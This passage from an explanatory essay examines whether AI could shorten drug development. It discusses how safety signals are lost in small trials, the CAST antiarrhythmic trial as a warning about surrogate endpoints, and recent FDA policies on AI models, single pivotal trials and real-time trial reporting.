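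This is a saving of 11% to 17%. At best, it would increase the number of complete rounds that fit into twenty years from 2.2 to 2.7.

The estimate depends heavily on the 54-month figure, which nobody measured directly. Early patients take the drug while researchers are still recruiting later ones, and the companion includes all of this overlap in the time that AI can't reduce. Faster recruitment would eliminate some of it. For zasocitinib, the psoriasis drug, waiting for the main result took only 28 weeks of the 67 months from Phase II to the expected decision. AI might save much more than 17% for a drug like that, and less for one meant to prevent dementia. Koller also has a commercial interest in the argument, because insitro promotes itself as a company that understands disease.

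### How small can a trial of a very good drug be?

The estimates so far assume that drugs will be about as effective as today's. Amodei expects larger effects. For a measurement such as lung capacity, doubling the effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter. If AI produced drugs several times as good as current ones, researchers could show the benefit in a few dozen people, and many objections about cost and recruitment would be much weaker.

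But the number of patients needed to detect a harm does not fall when the benefit grows. If a drug seriously harms a share *h* of the people who take it, then

chance of seeing no cases among *n* people = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If a drug harms 1 person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to reduce the chance of seeing no cases to 5%. As a rule of thumb, if none of the *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

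The table shows both calculations for trials with an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The benefit is in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between patients.

| Benefit | Patients per group | Highest plausible rate of a harm that no patient on the drug suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 251 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 4.6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 17% |

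A trial with 16 patients on the drug could establish a very large benefit and still miss a harm that affects one patient in six.

Even 3,000 people are enough only if the harm almost never happens without the drug. Suppose 1 in 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke during the trial and the drug doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. If a harm takes years to develop, enrolling more people also cannot make up for a shorter trial.

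Present trials do not rule out such harms either, which weakens this argument as a defence of present practice. For drugs that people take long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, an international guideline from 1994 suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, including 100 for at least a year. By the rule of thumb, seeing no cases of a harm among 1,500 people rules out only a rate above 1 in 500, and seeing none among the 100 rules out only a rate above about 3% within a year, so doctors discover rarer harms after approval.

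How much this matters depends on the disease. If a drug cures most patients with a cancer that would otherwise kill them within a year, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is no reason to delay it. If ten million fairly healthy people take a pill to slow ageing, the same risk means 10,000 deaths. Large safety trials are therefore hardest to give up for ageing, one of the areas where Amodei most wants surrogate endpoints. After a small trial, a regulator could approve such a drug for people at high risk, then widen its use as safety data accumulated.

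### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

A small trial of a very effective drug is also informative only if the drug affects the outcome that matters. The standard cautionary example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded in the late 1980s. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced many extra beats. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, hoping to prevent sudden death.

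The CAST researchers first gave patients a drug and kept in the trial those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, when the difference became clear.

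The drugs had already succeeded in these patients by the surrogate measure, the count of extra beats, before the comparison began. But they also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which could set off a fatal rhythm in a heart scarred by an earlier attack. The count could not reveal that effect. A trial that relied on it might have needed only 16 patients per group, and in ten months it would have recorded about one death on the drug and perhaps one on placebo.

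More computing power would probably not have helped. A model trained on patient records from the early 1980s would have found the same link between extra beats and death that doctors had found, but no large randomised trial had yet shown what happened when a drug removed the beats. The case supports Teslo's argument that models need results from people who took the treatment. It does not prove that prediction is impossible, because a simulation with enough data on the electrical behaviour of scarred hearts might have suggested the danger.

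Surrogates can also work very well. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths, and Swedish data showed that patients' life expectancy had recovered. Imatinib blocks the abnormal protein that drives this leukaemia, and the blood count measures the disease itself. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, were only a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them left the damage in place. Companies and regulators can sometimes tell from the biology which kind of surrogate they have, but for Alzheimer's or ageing they mostly cannot yet.

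### What regulators have changed

The FDA has moved towards accepting computed evidence case by case. Under its draft guidance from January 2025, a company should define the question it will use an AI model to answer, then assess how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. In one example, a model is used to predict which trial participants are at low risk of a dangerous reaction and can go home instead of staying in hospital for observation. A wrong prediction could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence that the model is reliable. In April 2025 the agency announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, with computer models of toxicity among the replacements.

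This is less than Amodei asked for, because a company can't know in advance which predictions would let it skip a test. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi, suggests making such decisions more predictable by having the FDA state which uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve and accept any other evidence that resolves it. Laboratory comparison can often resolve the uncertainty about a close copy of an existing antibody without another efficacy trial, but only a trial in patients can do so for an Alzheimer's drug with an unproven target. Epstein and Niazi also want companies to check models against outcomes in real patients, not only against other models.

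The most important change for ordinary drugs is probably the new default of one pivotal trial instead of two, which doesn't require AI. Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997, according to *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. At an average of $33.5 million per trial and 1.9 Phase III candidates per approval, dropping one trial per candidate would save about $64 million of the roughly $400 million spent on trials per approved drug. The same budget would then produce up to 19% more drugs. The real gain will be smaller because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial already, according to AJMC. Companies also often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves more money than time.

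The main risk of requiring one trial instead of two is that more ineffective drugs will pass. Prasad and Makary calculate that an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. The number of ineffective drugs that pass also depends on how many are tested. The table assumes that each trial detects 90% of the effective drugs.

| Share of drugs entering Phase III that work | Share of passing drugs that don't work, one trial | Share of passing drugs that don't work, two trials |
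|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

About 58% of drugs succeed in Phase III today, which is closest to the top row, so the loss of certainty is modest. It would become serious if cheaper discovery led companies to send many weak candidates into late trials. The one-trial default is therefore safer if Amodei is right about the quality of future drugs than if AI mainly increases their number.

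Running only one trial also means fewer people in whom to spot side effects. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports the concern that even a large single trial may not reveal all the risks of a drug that millions of people could take, such as one for high cholesterol or diabetes. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials also criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. Prasad and Makary write that the agency may still ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or when the first trial used a surrogate endpoint. A company that saves time by using a surrogate endpoint may therefore still have to pay for a second trial.

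Even one conventional trial may be impossible for treatments made for individual patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February 2026 on such therapies. Under this guidance, the FDA would rely more on evidence that the treatment corrects a known cause of the disease. This approach suits disorders caused by one faulty gene, but it would be a poor basis for approving most drugs, since drugs with plausible mechanisms often fail in Phase II.

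The FDA is also trying to shorten the gaps between trials. In April 2026 it announced two trials that report results to the agency while they are still running. AstraZeneca is testing a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, in Phase II, and Amgen is testing one for small cell lung cancer in Phase Ib. Software extracts selected signs of benefit and harm from the trial sites' data and sends them to reviewers, who normally wait until the company has collected and analysed all the data. Reviewers see only the measures that they and the company agreed on beforehand, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*.

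If this removes most of the pause between phases, which lasted 25 months for rentosertib, it could save more time than better molecule design. But waiting for regulators is only part of the pause. A company still needs time to raise money, make more of the drug and plan the next trial.

Checking results repeatedly during a trial also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test an ineffective drug five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. They can prevent this increase by setting a stricter threshold for each test in advance. This precaution matters more when reviewers use early results to decide whether a drug can move to the next stage early than when they are only monitoring safety.

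The FDA also proposed a wider pilot for early trials, in which companies would use AI to help choose doses, monitor safety and run trials more efficiently. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that the pilot will follow a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Companies and outside experts already disagree about how much reviewers should see. Delaney (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says pilot participants should never have to disclose source code, model weights or proprietary training data. Epstein and Niazi want reviewers to see the training data, assumptions and known failures of any model that supports an approval. If reviewers can't check whether a model's training data came from patients like those in a trial, they will have little reason to let its predictions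 replace part of that trial.

There is little evidence so far that the FDA's approach makes trials faster. The FDA received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, so the data connection works. The agency planned to choose participants for the wider pilot in August 2026. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) quotes the FDA's head of AI as saying the approach could save "months, if not years". But IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Clinical Trial Pilot* (2026), updated on 10 November, reports no results that confirm this.
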